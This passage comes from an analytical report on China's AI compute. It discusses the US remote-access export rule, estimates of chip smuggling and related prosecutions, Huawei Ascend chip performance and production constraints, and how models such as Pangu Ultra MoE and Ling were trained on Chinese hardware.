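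"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000, which about 330 B200s would reach. INF Tech's cluster has seven times that threshold, and ByteDance's planned cluster would have more than a hundred times. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as a unit.

The limit still allows some training. A cluster of 758 H100s would stay just under it and could repeat V3's pre-training in about five months if each chip ran as fast as DeepSeek's did. A run ten times as large would take four years on the same cluster.

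The rule restricts supplying chips to a data centre, not using them remotely. A chip that never leaves the United States is not an export, so the rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a US data centre. The House Select Committee had recommended one restriction on exported chips and a separate one on cloud providers in the United States.

If a data centre starts providing significant computing power to Chinese customers after its chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever transfers the chips needs a licence for the change. Data centres that already served such customers before the rule was published have 90 days to obtain one. Those that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions", which could block their next shipments but would not require them to switch off the chips they have.

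BIS will review these applications case by case, so it could still allow some of the clusters to continue.

The one exception based on type of use covers commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It is particularly useful to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. But a customer can later switch the same B200s from recommending videos to training a language model, so the exception depends on the data centre knowing what its customer is running.

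The second requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A seller needs a licence even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster says the exporter or whoever transfers the chips must meet these requirements.

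That exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. An American cloud company could bring 1,000 B200s into Malaysia for its own use without a licence, but it would need one if it planned to rent them all to Alibaba for training.

| Part of the rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Licence to supply data centres that will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies | From 19 November 2026 |
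| Licence for a data centre that starts doing so later | From 19 November 2026, when its use changes |
| Licence for data centres that did so before publication | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Licence to supply the five countries | From 19 November 2026 |
| Shipments already on their way | 30 days' grace if they meet certain conditions |

The rule uses the arms embargo list to determine which customers count, and it gives 90 days to data centres that already serve them. Some press accounts described the rule differently. Johnson wrote that the first requirement applied to data centres in countries under an arms embargo, and that companies with pending chip sales had 90 days to get licences.

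The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect without the usual prior public comment period. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still change the rule.

### How many chips were smuggled

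Nobody has a count of the chips that entered China without a licence. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000.

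Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from reported cases and other indirect evidence. Their range is wide because a few large undiscovered shipments would greatly change the total. If all the smuggled chips were as fast as an H100, the median estimate would represent nearly the combined arithmetic speed of all the H20s that Nvidia sold legally in China that year, and the low estimate only about 7 per cent of it. The estimate therefore supports the view that smuggling was substantial, but it is too uncertain to give a precise share of China's computing power.

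In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20. Sellers were asking about $489,000 for a server with eight B200s. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, equivalent to about 37,000 H100s. The Financial Times estimate covers a shorter period than Grunewald and Fist's and rests on different evidence, so comparing them doesn't show whether smuggling rose or fell.

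### Prosecutions

The figures from US criminal cases are smaller but more certain. The table lists one case from the House Select Committee on the CCP and three that the Justice Department announced.

| Announced | Charges | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | Two people charged with violating the Export Control Reform Act | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips in at least 21 shipments |
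| November 2025, Florida | Four people charged with conspiracy to break export law, smuggling and money laundering | 400 A100s exported; attempts to send H100 systems and 50 H200s |
| December 2025, Texas | One man and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export; two others charged | At least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported |
| March 2026, New York | Three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, charged with conspiring to break export law | Servers worth $2.5 billion sold to a company in South-East Asia, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks |

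Apart from the guilty pleas in Texas, these are allegations. The Texas and New York cases involve at least $670 million of hardware sent to or intended for China. That is about 18,000 chips at $38,000 each, including a share of the server, which is roughly the Chinese price of an H200 in 2025. This is an eighth of the median estimate for 2024, although the shipments continued into 2025 and the authorities intercepted some of them.

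Police in Singapore also arrested nine people in February 2025, and prosecutors charged three of them with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The government valued the servers at about $390 million. It was not clear at the time whether the servers had ended up in China.

These totals don't show which models the chips trained. A smuggled H200 could equally have gone to a university, a cloud company or a business running a finished model. Investigators would need evidence from the lab that trained a particular frontier model to connect that model with smuggled chips.

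### The allegations about Blackwell chips

In the most specific allegation of this kind, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the operation described, which it called "farfetched", but would follow up any tip.

In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model, V4, on Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. If so, someone had exported them without a licence, because the US government had never approved Blackwell sales to China. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

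Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. China's embassy in Washington objected in general terms to the way the United States uses national security to justify trade restrictions. The official published no photographs, shipping records or technical data with the claim.

At the same share of peak speed, about 900 B200s could have repeated V3's pre-training in the original 54 days. A run ten times as large would have needed about 9,000, far fewer than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled in one year. The allegation is therefore plausible in scale, but that is not evidence that it is true. The official may have had intelligence that the government could not release. The claim also came while Washington was arguing about how many chips to sell to China, and each side had an interest in how people saw DeepSeek's success.

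The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. If the official is right, finding no such signs in V4 would not count against the allegation, and the allegation would be very hard to test from the model alone.

According to a claim that emerged in November 2026, based on technical signs of this sort, leading Chinese models appear to have been trained on Grace Blackwell systems. These systems combine Nvidia's Grace processors with Blackwell GPUs and include the GB200 racks that INF Tech used in Jakarta.

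Chinese labs could have used the chips abroad, which would explain these signs without any smuggling. Until 19 November 2026 a Chinese lab could lawfully rent Grace Blackwell systems from a foreign owner, and a model trained in Jakarta would look the same as one trained on identical racks in Inner Mongolia. This explanation is most plausible for labs such as Alibaba, which reportedly trained abroad. It is less plausible for DeepSeek if the Financial Times was right that DeepSeek trained its models in China.

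Code for Blackwell chips in a lab's software is even weaker evidence of smuggling. Labs that publish their models often write such code so that users in other countries can run the models efficiently, whatever hardware the labs used for training. Stronger evidence would have to show that the machines were in China, for example through serial numbers, delivery records or training logs.

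## Huawei's Ascend chips: performance, production and memory supply

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main alternative to Nvidia chips inside China. In May 2026 Morgan Stanley forecast that Huawei would take 62 per cent of China's domestic AI chip market that year, Cambricon 14 per cent, and Baidu and Alibaba about 5 per cent each, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*. Washington can restrict the parts and machines Huawei needs to make its chips, but it cannot stop Huawei from delivering finished chips to Chinese labs.

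### The 910B, 910C and 950

An Ascend chip is a package of memory and one or two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The 910B has one die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while the 910C has two dies and eight stacks. The 950PR and 950DT have the same newer pair of dies but different memory.

The table lists each Ascend chip above a comparable Nvidia chip. Interconnect bandwidth is the total for both directions. The 910B's speed is calculated from the H100-equivalent figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and its memory and interconnect bandwidth are assumed to be half the 910C's. The 950's 16-bit speed is assumed to be half its 8-bit speed.

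| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 8-bit speed and format | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 330 | about 660, INT8 | 64 | about 1.6 | about 400 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624, INT8 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 |
| Ascend 910C | about 780 | about 1,560, INT8 | 128 | 3.2 | about 800 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979, FP8 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 500 | 1,000, FP8 | 128 | 1.6 | 2,000 |
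| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296, FP8 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 1,000, FP8 | 144 or 96 | 4.0 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979, FP8 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |

The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is 79 per cent of the H100's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it delivered only 60 per cent of the H100's performance. Software probably accounts for most of the gap between the two figures.

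The 910B and 910C cannot calculate in FP8, but they support INT8, which stores values as evenly spaced whole numbers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* argues that INT8 is as efficient as FP8 for running a trained model. INT8 is harder to use in training because the error signals range from very large to very small, so a lab would normally train on these chips in BF16. The 950 adds standard FP8, a version of FP8 with a scaling factor for each small block of numbers, a 4-bit format, and HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format.

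In 16-bit arithmetic, the newer 950 is slower than the 910C. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, compared with about 12,500 for the 910C. McGuire takes this as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China. A lab that trains in FP8 would still gain from the 950, which performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, compared with the 910C's 780 trillion at 16 bits.

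Smaller dies probably explain much of the lost speed. Epoch AI, in a September 2026 analysis, puts each die in the 910C at about 665 square millimetres and each die in the 950 at about 400. It thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size to improve its yield, the share of dies that work. One defect usually ruins the whole die it falls on, so large dies fail more often:

share of good dies ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

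The real share of dies that work is not public, so Epoch AI uses 70 per cent as an illustration for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and 18 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies. A standard wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories print dies, would then yield about 62 working dies of the smaller size or 19 of the larger.

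The 950PR and 950DT handle different stages of inference. The PR has cheaper, slower memory and mainly processes users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The DT has faster memory for generating answers and for training. Huawei scheduled the PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the DT for the fourth.

Morgan Stanley's data show the 950 producing 50 to 150 per cent more tokens per second than the H20, according to The Next Web. That gain is plausible for the DT, which has the H20's memory bandwidth and more than three times its arithmetic speed, but the PR cannot achieve it in every use. A model with 60 gigabytes of parameters would need 37.5 milliseconds to generate one token for a single user on a PR, compared with 15 on an H20, because the PR reads its memory much more slowly.

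### Linking hundreds of chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910Cs in 16 racks, 12 for servers and four for network switches. Together the chips reach about 300,000 TFLOPS, almost twice the 162,000 TFLOPS of an Nvidia rack with 72 B200-class chips. About seven of Huawei's systems match the combined peak speed of the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3. If the 60 per cent figure also held for training, a lab would need nine.

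CloudMatrix's main advantage is its network. In DeepSeek's H800 cluster, data moved about four times as fast within an eight-chip server as between servers. In CloudMatrix, each 910C can send about 400 gigabytes per second to the rest of the system, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that bandwidth falls by less than 3 per cent between servers. The network is also "non-blocking", meaning it can carry every chip's traffic at full speed at once. A lab can therefore spread a model's experts over hundreds of chips without DeepSeek's limit of four servers per token. The system's 49 terabytes of HBM are more than four times what a model of V3's size needs for its parameters and running averages in ordinary 16-bit training.

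CloudMatrix uses roughly 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's comparable racks. Its chips are made with an older manufacturing process, and a system with more chips needs more links. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, explained in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that copper cables can join two cabinets at most. Longer connections need optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back.

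The power saved in Huawei's next large system gives an idea of how much the links between chips consume. The Atlas 960E will connect 4,096 chips with a new type of optical part that replaces 48,000 ordinary modules. Newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), which reprints the company's announcement, puts the saving at more than 550 kilowatts, which is about 134 watts per chip.

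More links also mean more failures. If each optical module failed once in 100 years on average, 48,000 of them would still produce 480 failures a year, more than one a day. A single failure can interrupt a training run, because all the chips must finish a step before the next can begin. Xu said Huawei's equipment detects a broken optical path within about 100 nanoseconds and switches to another, and that its optical links are now 100 times more reliable. The company has not published failure rates from large training runs that would let outsiders check these claims.

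Huawei has so far shown smaller successors than it announced in 2025:

| System | Announced in 2025 | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 910Cs | In commercial use |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 950DTs, late 2026 | Huawei showed a machine with 1,024 chips in July |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 960s, late 2027 | Huawei unveiled a version with up to 4,096 chips, due in the second half of 2027 |

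The full Atlas 950 would connect its chips in a hierarchy, whereas CloudMatrix connects all its chips equally. Epoch AI describes 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups joined by another layer of switches. Huawei advertises two terabytes per second for each chip, which is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the network. Two chips at opposite ends of the system may get much less, because their traffic shares the upper layers with traffic from other chips. The machine shown in July was the size of one group, so it did not test the connections between groups, which are the hardest part of the design.

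### What an engineer must rewrite

Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software platform is CANN. Simple models are easy to move between the two. Most labs write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework, and Huawei provides an adapter that runs PyTorch programs on Ascend chips with few changes.

The hard part is the code that frontier labs write underneath PyTorch to speed up training. Much of it is kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation, such as attention, directly on the chip.

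| Part of the software | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips | Work for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model description | PyTorch | PyTorch with Huawei's adapter | Small changes |
| Custom kernels | CUDA or PTX | Ascend C | Rewrite and tune again |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL | Replace, then plan the traffic for a different network |
| Low-precision arithmetic | FP8 | BF16 or INT8 on the 910 series, FP8 on the 950 | Choose formats and test accuracy again |

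Engineers cannot translate a CUDA kernel line by line for an Ascend chip, because Nvidia's and Huawei's chips work differently. In CUDA, an engineer writes instructions for one small thread, and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once, each with its own data. A 910-series chip instead applies each instruction to a whole block of numbers. Each of its dies has 24 cores for multiplying matrices and 48 separate cores for other operations, and a fast kernel has to keep both kinds supplied with data. DeepSeek, for example, reserved 20 of an H800's 132 processors for communication, a technique that engineers would have to redesign for Ascend.

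DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code for CANN, Huawei's software platform for Ascend chips, according to The Next Web. Software also makes a large difference to speed. Epoch AI cites a test in which two inference programs on the same type of Nvidia rack produced 1,920 and 9,228 tokens per second per GPU.

Huawei has tried to narrow the gap in hardware and software. The Ascend 950 can run CUDA-style threads as well as block instructions. It also fetches memory in 128-byte pieces instead of 512-byte ones, so a program reading scattered 64-byte items wastes half of each fetch rather than seven-eighths. In 2025 Huawei promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of the year, which would let labs fix problems themselves. It also said it would give outside developers 1,500 PFLOPS of computing a year, equal to five CloudMatrix systems.

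### Dies from TSMC and SMIC

The US government cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), reports that Huawei still obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries, in violation of the export controls. That is enough for 1.45 million 910C chips, which use two dies each. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months.

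Huawei's other supplier is SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. SMIC therefore prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips.

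SMIC has enough capacity to make up for its poor yields. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If Huawei got 20,000 a month, even the 19 good dies per wafer calculated above would be enough for about 2.3 million 910Cs a year. With 62 good dies per wafer, Huawei could make more than seven million 950s a year.

McGuire is more sceptical and suggests that TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies in the 910B and 910C. If so, SMIC had little experience of making large AI dies when the TSMC stock ran down. A teardown of 910Cs found TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, but it covered only a few chips and so cannot establish where all the others came from.

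### From memory stacks to finished chips

Patel and colleagues, like Epoch AI, conclude that HBM limits Huawei's output more than dies do. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the US restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Seven million of Samsung's stacks arrived in the month between the announcement of the rule and the date when companies had to comply.

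Epoch AI estimates how many more chips Huawei could make from this stockpile in 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks and that 80 per cent of chips survive packaging, the step that joins dies and memory. Huawei loses all the memory in any package that fails.

1. Huawei's share was 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks.
2. By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which contain 6.08 million stacks.
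3. Allowing for failed packages, it used 6.08 million ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million, which left 2.8 million.
4. These could go into 350,000 910Cs, of which 80 per cent, or 280,000, would work.

The result depends heavily on the packaging yield. At a yield of 70 per cent, Huawei would already have used more of its memory and could make only 150,000 more chips, compared with 410,000 at 90 per cent. Epoch AI adds 150,000 910Cs because it thinks smuggled HBM went into some of the 2025 chips, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026. It infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls its estimate "highly speculative".

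Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. By October 2025, CXMT had delivered samples of HBM3, which is newer than most of the Samsung stock, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. In January 2026, technical problems and pressure to use Chinese equipment were delaying mass production, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT had started making the faster HBM3E in small quantities. Mass production of HBM3E could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

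Huawei has partly worked around the HBM shortage with its 950PR chip. It calls the chip's memory a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The memory is slower, so the chip has half the 910C's bandwidth.

Memory is also smuggled into China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information into one route. Whether a package needs a US licence depends on its processor, so smugglers have companies outside China attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak to need one. Couriers take the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks break in the process. The investigation relied on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with the export rules.

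A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, not far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip. This increase supports the view that memory is the scarcest part.

### Why the production forecasts differ

| Forecast | Date | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Main assumption |
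|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | June 2025 | 200,000 | none given | Covers all Chinese AI chips |
| Patel and colleagues, SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | Foreign HBM runs out, and CXMT makes 2 million stacks |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | Matches the higher public estimates and assumes further growth |
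| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | Doubles the median case |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Adds up each source of memory, including memory other than HBM |

Patel and colleagues predicted that Ascend production would fall sharply in 2026, while Epoch AI predicted that it would nearly double, although both used the same count of stockpiled HBM. Half of Epoch AI's total consists of 750,000 950PRs, which need no HBM. The rest is 430,000 910Cs made with old or smuggled memory, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. The two forecasts are therefore close for chips with new Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for large-scale inference and modern reinforcement learning.

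McGuire set his 2025 forecast at the top of the range of public estimates as he understood it, rather than calculating it from memory supply. He wrote that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips that year, but the SemiAnalysis article by Patel and colleagues gives that range for 2026 and 805,000 for 2025. McGuire's high case for 2025, which he describes as very aggressive, is therefore almost the same as SemiAnalysis's main estimate.

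Morgan Stanley's May 2026 forecast covers market share, not the number of chips. The Next Web reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. That would average $8,000 a chip for 1.5 million chips, or $12,000 for a million. Either average is possible because half the chips may be the cheaper 950PR, so the revenue figure is consistent with both Epoch AI's estimate and McGuire's median case. Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites.

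The number of chips is a poor measure of their usefulness for training. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million Ascend chips converts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Only the 910Cs and 950DTs, half of the total, have the memory bandwidth that Huawei considers necessary for training.

In September 2026, Huawei said that customers were using more than 1,000 of its systems of linked chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) applies this figure to 910C systems, which would mean up to 384,000 chips, while Dong (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, applies it to the newer 950 systems. TechNode's version is more plausible, since a thousand Ascend 950 systems of the size shown in July would contain over a million chips.

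*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. This casts doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory. CFi.CN's investor news item *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026) says that Huawei's own HBM design bonds five memory wafers directly on top of one another. That could make stacking easier, but Huawei would still need a supplier for the wafers.

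Huawei has also moved its next training chip, the 960DT, forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to Dong. The Information reported that the chip will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and that Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. On Huawei's 2025 roadmap, the 960 has twice the 950's speed but 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller 950DT. Each gigabyte would therefore support a third less computing speed, so if memory supply still limits production, switching to the faster chip could lower the total computing power Huawei produces.

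## Models trained on Chinese chips: Pangu Ultra MoE, Ling and others

Several Chinese companies have trained large models on Chinese processors. Pre-training is the most demanding stage for chips because thousands of them must work together for weeks without faults that spoil the model. Post-training usually needs far fewer chips, and inference can use software that is much easier to adapt. Companies and newspapers often describe models as "trained on Chinese chips" without distinguishing between these stages.

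*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a technical report by Huawei's Pangu team, is one of the most detailed published accounts of pre-training on Chinese chips. It describes a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 718 billion total and 39 billion active parameters, which Huawei trained on about 6,000 of its Ascend processors.

### How Huawei chose the model's shape

The best architecture for a model trained on Nvidia chips may not be the best for one trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training several 700-billion-parameter models to compare architectures would have cost too much, so Huawei settled some design questions by testing a small model and the rest by simulation.

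The small model had 20 billion total and 1.6 billion active parameters. With the active parameters held constant, 256 small experts gave a clearly lower training loss than 64 or 128 larger ones, while 512 added little. Including a shared expert also lowered the loss slightly. Huawei then searched for the full-size design:

1. It set a target of about 700 billion parameters and used a published formula relating a model's depth to its width to exclude poor shapes. About 10,000 designs remained.
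2. For each design, the simulator divided a training step into single operations, such as one matrix multiplication or one transfer between chips. It estimated how long each would take on an Ascend 910B.
3. The simulator tried different ways of dividing the work among the chips, allowed for operations that could run at the same time, and added up the total.
4. It repeated the exercise for inference, and the team picked the design that did best overall.

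Before the search, Huawei checked the simulator against a real 4.2-billion-parameter model on 128 chips. The simulator predicted 3.03 seconds per step, and the actual time was 3.40. For the final model, it predicted 15.49 seconds, and the actual time was 17.20. Both predictions were about 10 per cent too low because the simulator assumed perfectly even workloads. If the error was similar for every design, it would not change their ranking. But the test model had only four very large experts per layer, so it was a weak check on designs with 256 small ones.

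The winning design has 61 layers and represents each token by 7,680 numbers. Another of the eight best designs had 61 layers, 7,168 numbers per token and 256 experts, which is the shape of DeepSeek-V3. Huawei had in effect made V3 about 7 per cent wider:

671 billion × 7,680 ÷ 7,168 ≈ 719 billion parameters

Huawei's explanation is that Ascend chips have high arithmetic speed relative to their memory and link bandwidth. Widening a model adds more arithmetic than data movement, so the chips spend less time waiting for data. Adding layers helped less. In the simulation, the winning design trained almost 15 per cent faster than one of the same width with 66 layers, although about half of that difference arose because the 66-layer model had five more layers to compute.

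The team also chose the model's dimensions to suit the hardware. Ascend's matrix unit multiplies 16-by-16 blocks of numbers, so Huawei used multiples of 256, which still divide evenly into blocks of that size after being split across several chips.

### Arranging the experts and their traffic

Huawei divided the layers among 16 groups of chips, with each group passing its results to the next, as DeepSeek had done. Within each server, it also split individual matrix multiplications among eight chips, a technique called tensor parallelism that DeepSeek had avoided. It spread the experts in each layer over 32 chips in four servers, eight experts to a chip.

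Tokens reached their experts in two stages:

1. Chips in the same position in the four servers exchanged all their tokens, so that every server had a copy of each one.
2. Each server selected the tokens its own experts needed and passed them to the right chips over its faster internal links.

With Huawei's method, each token crosses between servers three times, once for each of the other servers. DeepSeek similarly reduced traffic between servers by sending each token to at most four of them. Huawei's method copies some tokens to servers that don't need them, but the model can still choose any eight experts.

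Huawei overlapped forward and backward passes, as DeepSeek had, so that the remaining communication could take place during calculation. But like Moonshot, it rejected DeepSeek's DualPipe method, partly because of the memory it takes. Huawei instead gave each group of chips two separate portions of the model, which cut idle time in the pipeline from 19.0 to 10.5 per cent. It reports that 95 per cent of communication took place during calculation.

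Chips also had to wait for those holding the busiest experts. Some training programs cap the number of tokens each expert may process and let the excess skip the layer. With a cap of one and a half times the average load, about 6 per cent of tokens skipped their experts in the 20-billion-parameter model and 8 per cent in the full-size one. Skipping also made the smaller model worse, so Huawei processed every token. Its program used recent steps to predict which experts would be busy and moved experts between chips to even out the load. This raised utilisation by about a tenth.

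### Utilisation before and after tuning

Before tuning, the model trained at 18.9 per cent model FLOP utilisation on about 4,000 chips. Afterwards it reached 30.0 per cent on about 6,000. Multiplying the starting figure by the cumulative gains in the report gives the effect of each change:

| Change | Utilisation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Recalculating only selected intermediate results and moving others to the server's ordinary memory | 21.9% |
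| Overlapping communication with calculation | 24.3% |
| Reducing delays in the servers' ordinary processors | 28.2% |
| Merging several small operations into one kernel | 30.0% |

The servers' CPUs send instructions to the Ascend chips, which sit idle when the CPUs fall behind. Removing these delays helped about as much as the memory changes and more than overlapping communication with computation.

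Huawei reports that the cluster processed 0.61 million tokens per second before tuning and 1.46 million afterwards. Throughput per chip rose from about 153 to 243 tokens per second, a 60 per cent increase that matches the rise in utilisation.

The 30 per cent itself is harder to reproduce. By the usual rule of thumb, each chip achieved:

6 × 39 billion × 1.46 million ÷ 6,000 ≈ 57 trillion FLOP per second

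If that was 30 per cent of the chip's peak, the peak would be only 190 trillion. The 910B, which Huawei simulated and presumably used, has an estimated peak of about 330 trillion. Against that peak, utilisation was about 17 per cent.

Much of the gap between 17 and 30 per cent may come from the comparisons between tokens, which the rule of thumb leaves out. Huawei tested its simulator with sequences of 8,192 tokens. If the full run used the same length, and the team counted every comparison including the unnecessary ones, each token would take about 50 per cent more arithmetic. The speed would then be about 87 trillion operations per second, or 26 per cent of the estimated peak. An official peak of around 290 trillion, slightly lower than the estimate, would explain the rest. The 30 per cent may therefore be correct by a generous count, but the 17 per cent is comparable with the 35 per cent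 calculated earlier for V3.

| | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 718 billion / 39 billion | 671 billion / 37 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Numbers per token | 7,680 | 7,168 |
| Experts per layer | 256 routed (8 used) and 1 shared | 256 routed (8 used) and 1 shared |
| Attention | Multi-head latent attention, 128 heads | Multi-head latent attention, 128 heads |
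| Chips | About 6,000 Ascends | 2,048 H800s |
| Chips sharing a layer's experts | 32 | 64 |
| Tensor parallelism in training | Yes, over 8 chips | No |
| Tokens per second, whole cluster | 1.46 million | 3.16 million |
| Tokens per second, per chip | 243 | 1,540 |

An H800 in DeepSeek's cluster did about six times as much useful arithmetic as an Ascend 910B in Huawei's. The H800's peak 16-bit speed is three times as high, and DeepSeek used about twice as large a share of its chips' peak as Huawei did, helped by FP8, which the 910B lacks. So Huawei's 6,000 chips did as much work as about 1,000 H800s. At that pace they would need 117 days to process V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, which took DeepSeek 54 days.

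In Huawei's own tests, the finished model scored close to DeepSeek-R1, which had come out four months earlier. It was slightly ahead on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (81.3 to 79.8 per cent) and slightly behind on the LiveCodeBench programming test (64.3 to 65.9). In September 2026 Huawei published the pre-training and post-training code for a successor, openPangu-2.0, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026).

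### Ling: one model on five kinds of chip

Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, could not get enough premium chips. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by its Ling team, describes training two MoE models on whatever chips were available. The larger model, Ling-Plus, has 290 billion total and 28.8 billion active parameters. Ant pre-trained it on nine trillion tokens using five kinds of accelerator, which the paper identifies only by letter.

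Moving a training run from one kind of chip to another caused two problems. Some operations that MoE models need were missing on certain platforms or behaved differently, so Ant worked with the manufacturers to standardise them and wrote software to handle the differences. Rounding also varied between platforms, and over a long run these individually negligible errors could add up to a noticeably different model.

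The image-and-text model in *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) ran entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. A single Huawei adapter redirected most of its Nvidia-specific commands, but the team still had to rewrite the code that runs many experts at once, because the original was a GPU kernel.

Combining clusters of different speeds is also inefficient, because the fast chips wait for the slow ones after every step. Ant's method, EDiT, lets each group of chips update its own copy of the model several times before the groups average their results. The groups can average after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps, so faster groups do more work in between. EDiT also leaves out any group whose results look abnormal. Ant calculates that the method could speed up training by up to 66 per cent where some chips lag behind.

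Loss spikes were a separate problem. In a spike, the model's error suddenly rises and then falls again. Short ones do little harm, but longer ones sometimes reduced test scores almost to the level of guessing. When Ant's program detected a spike, it took three steps:

1. It discarded the adjustment from that training step.
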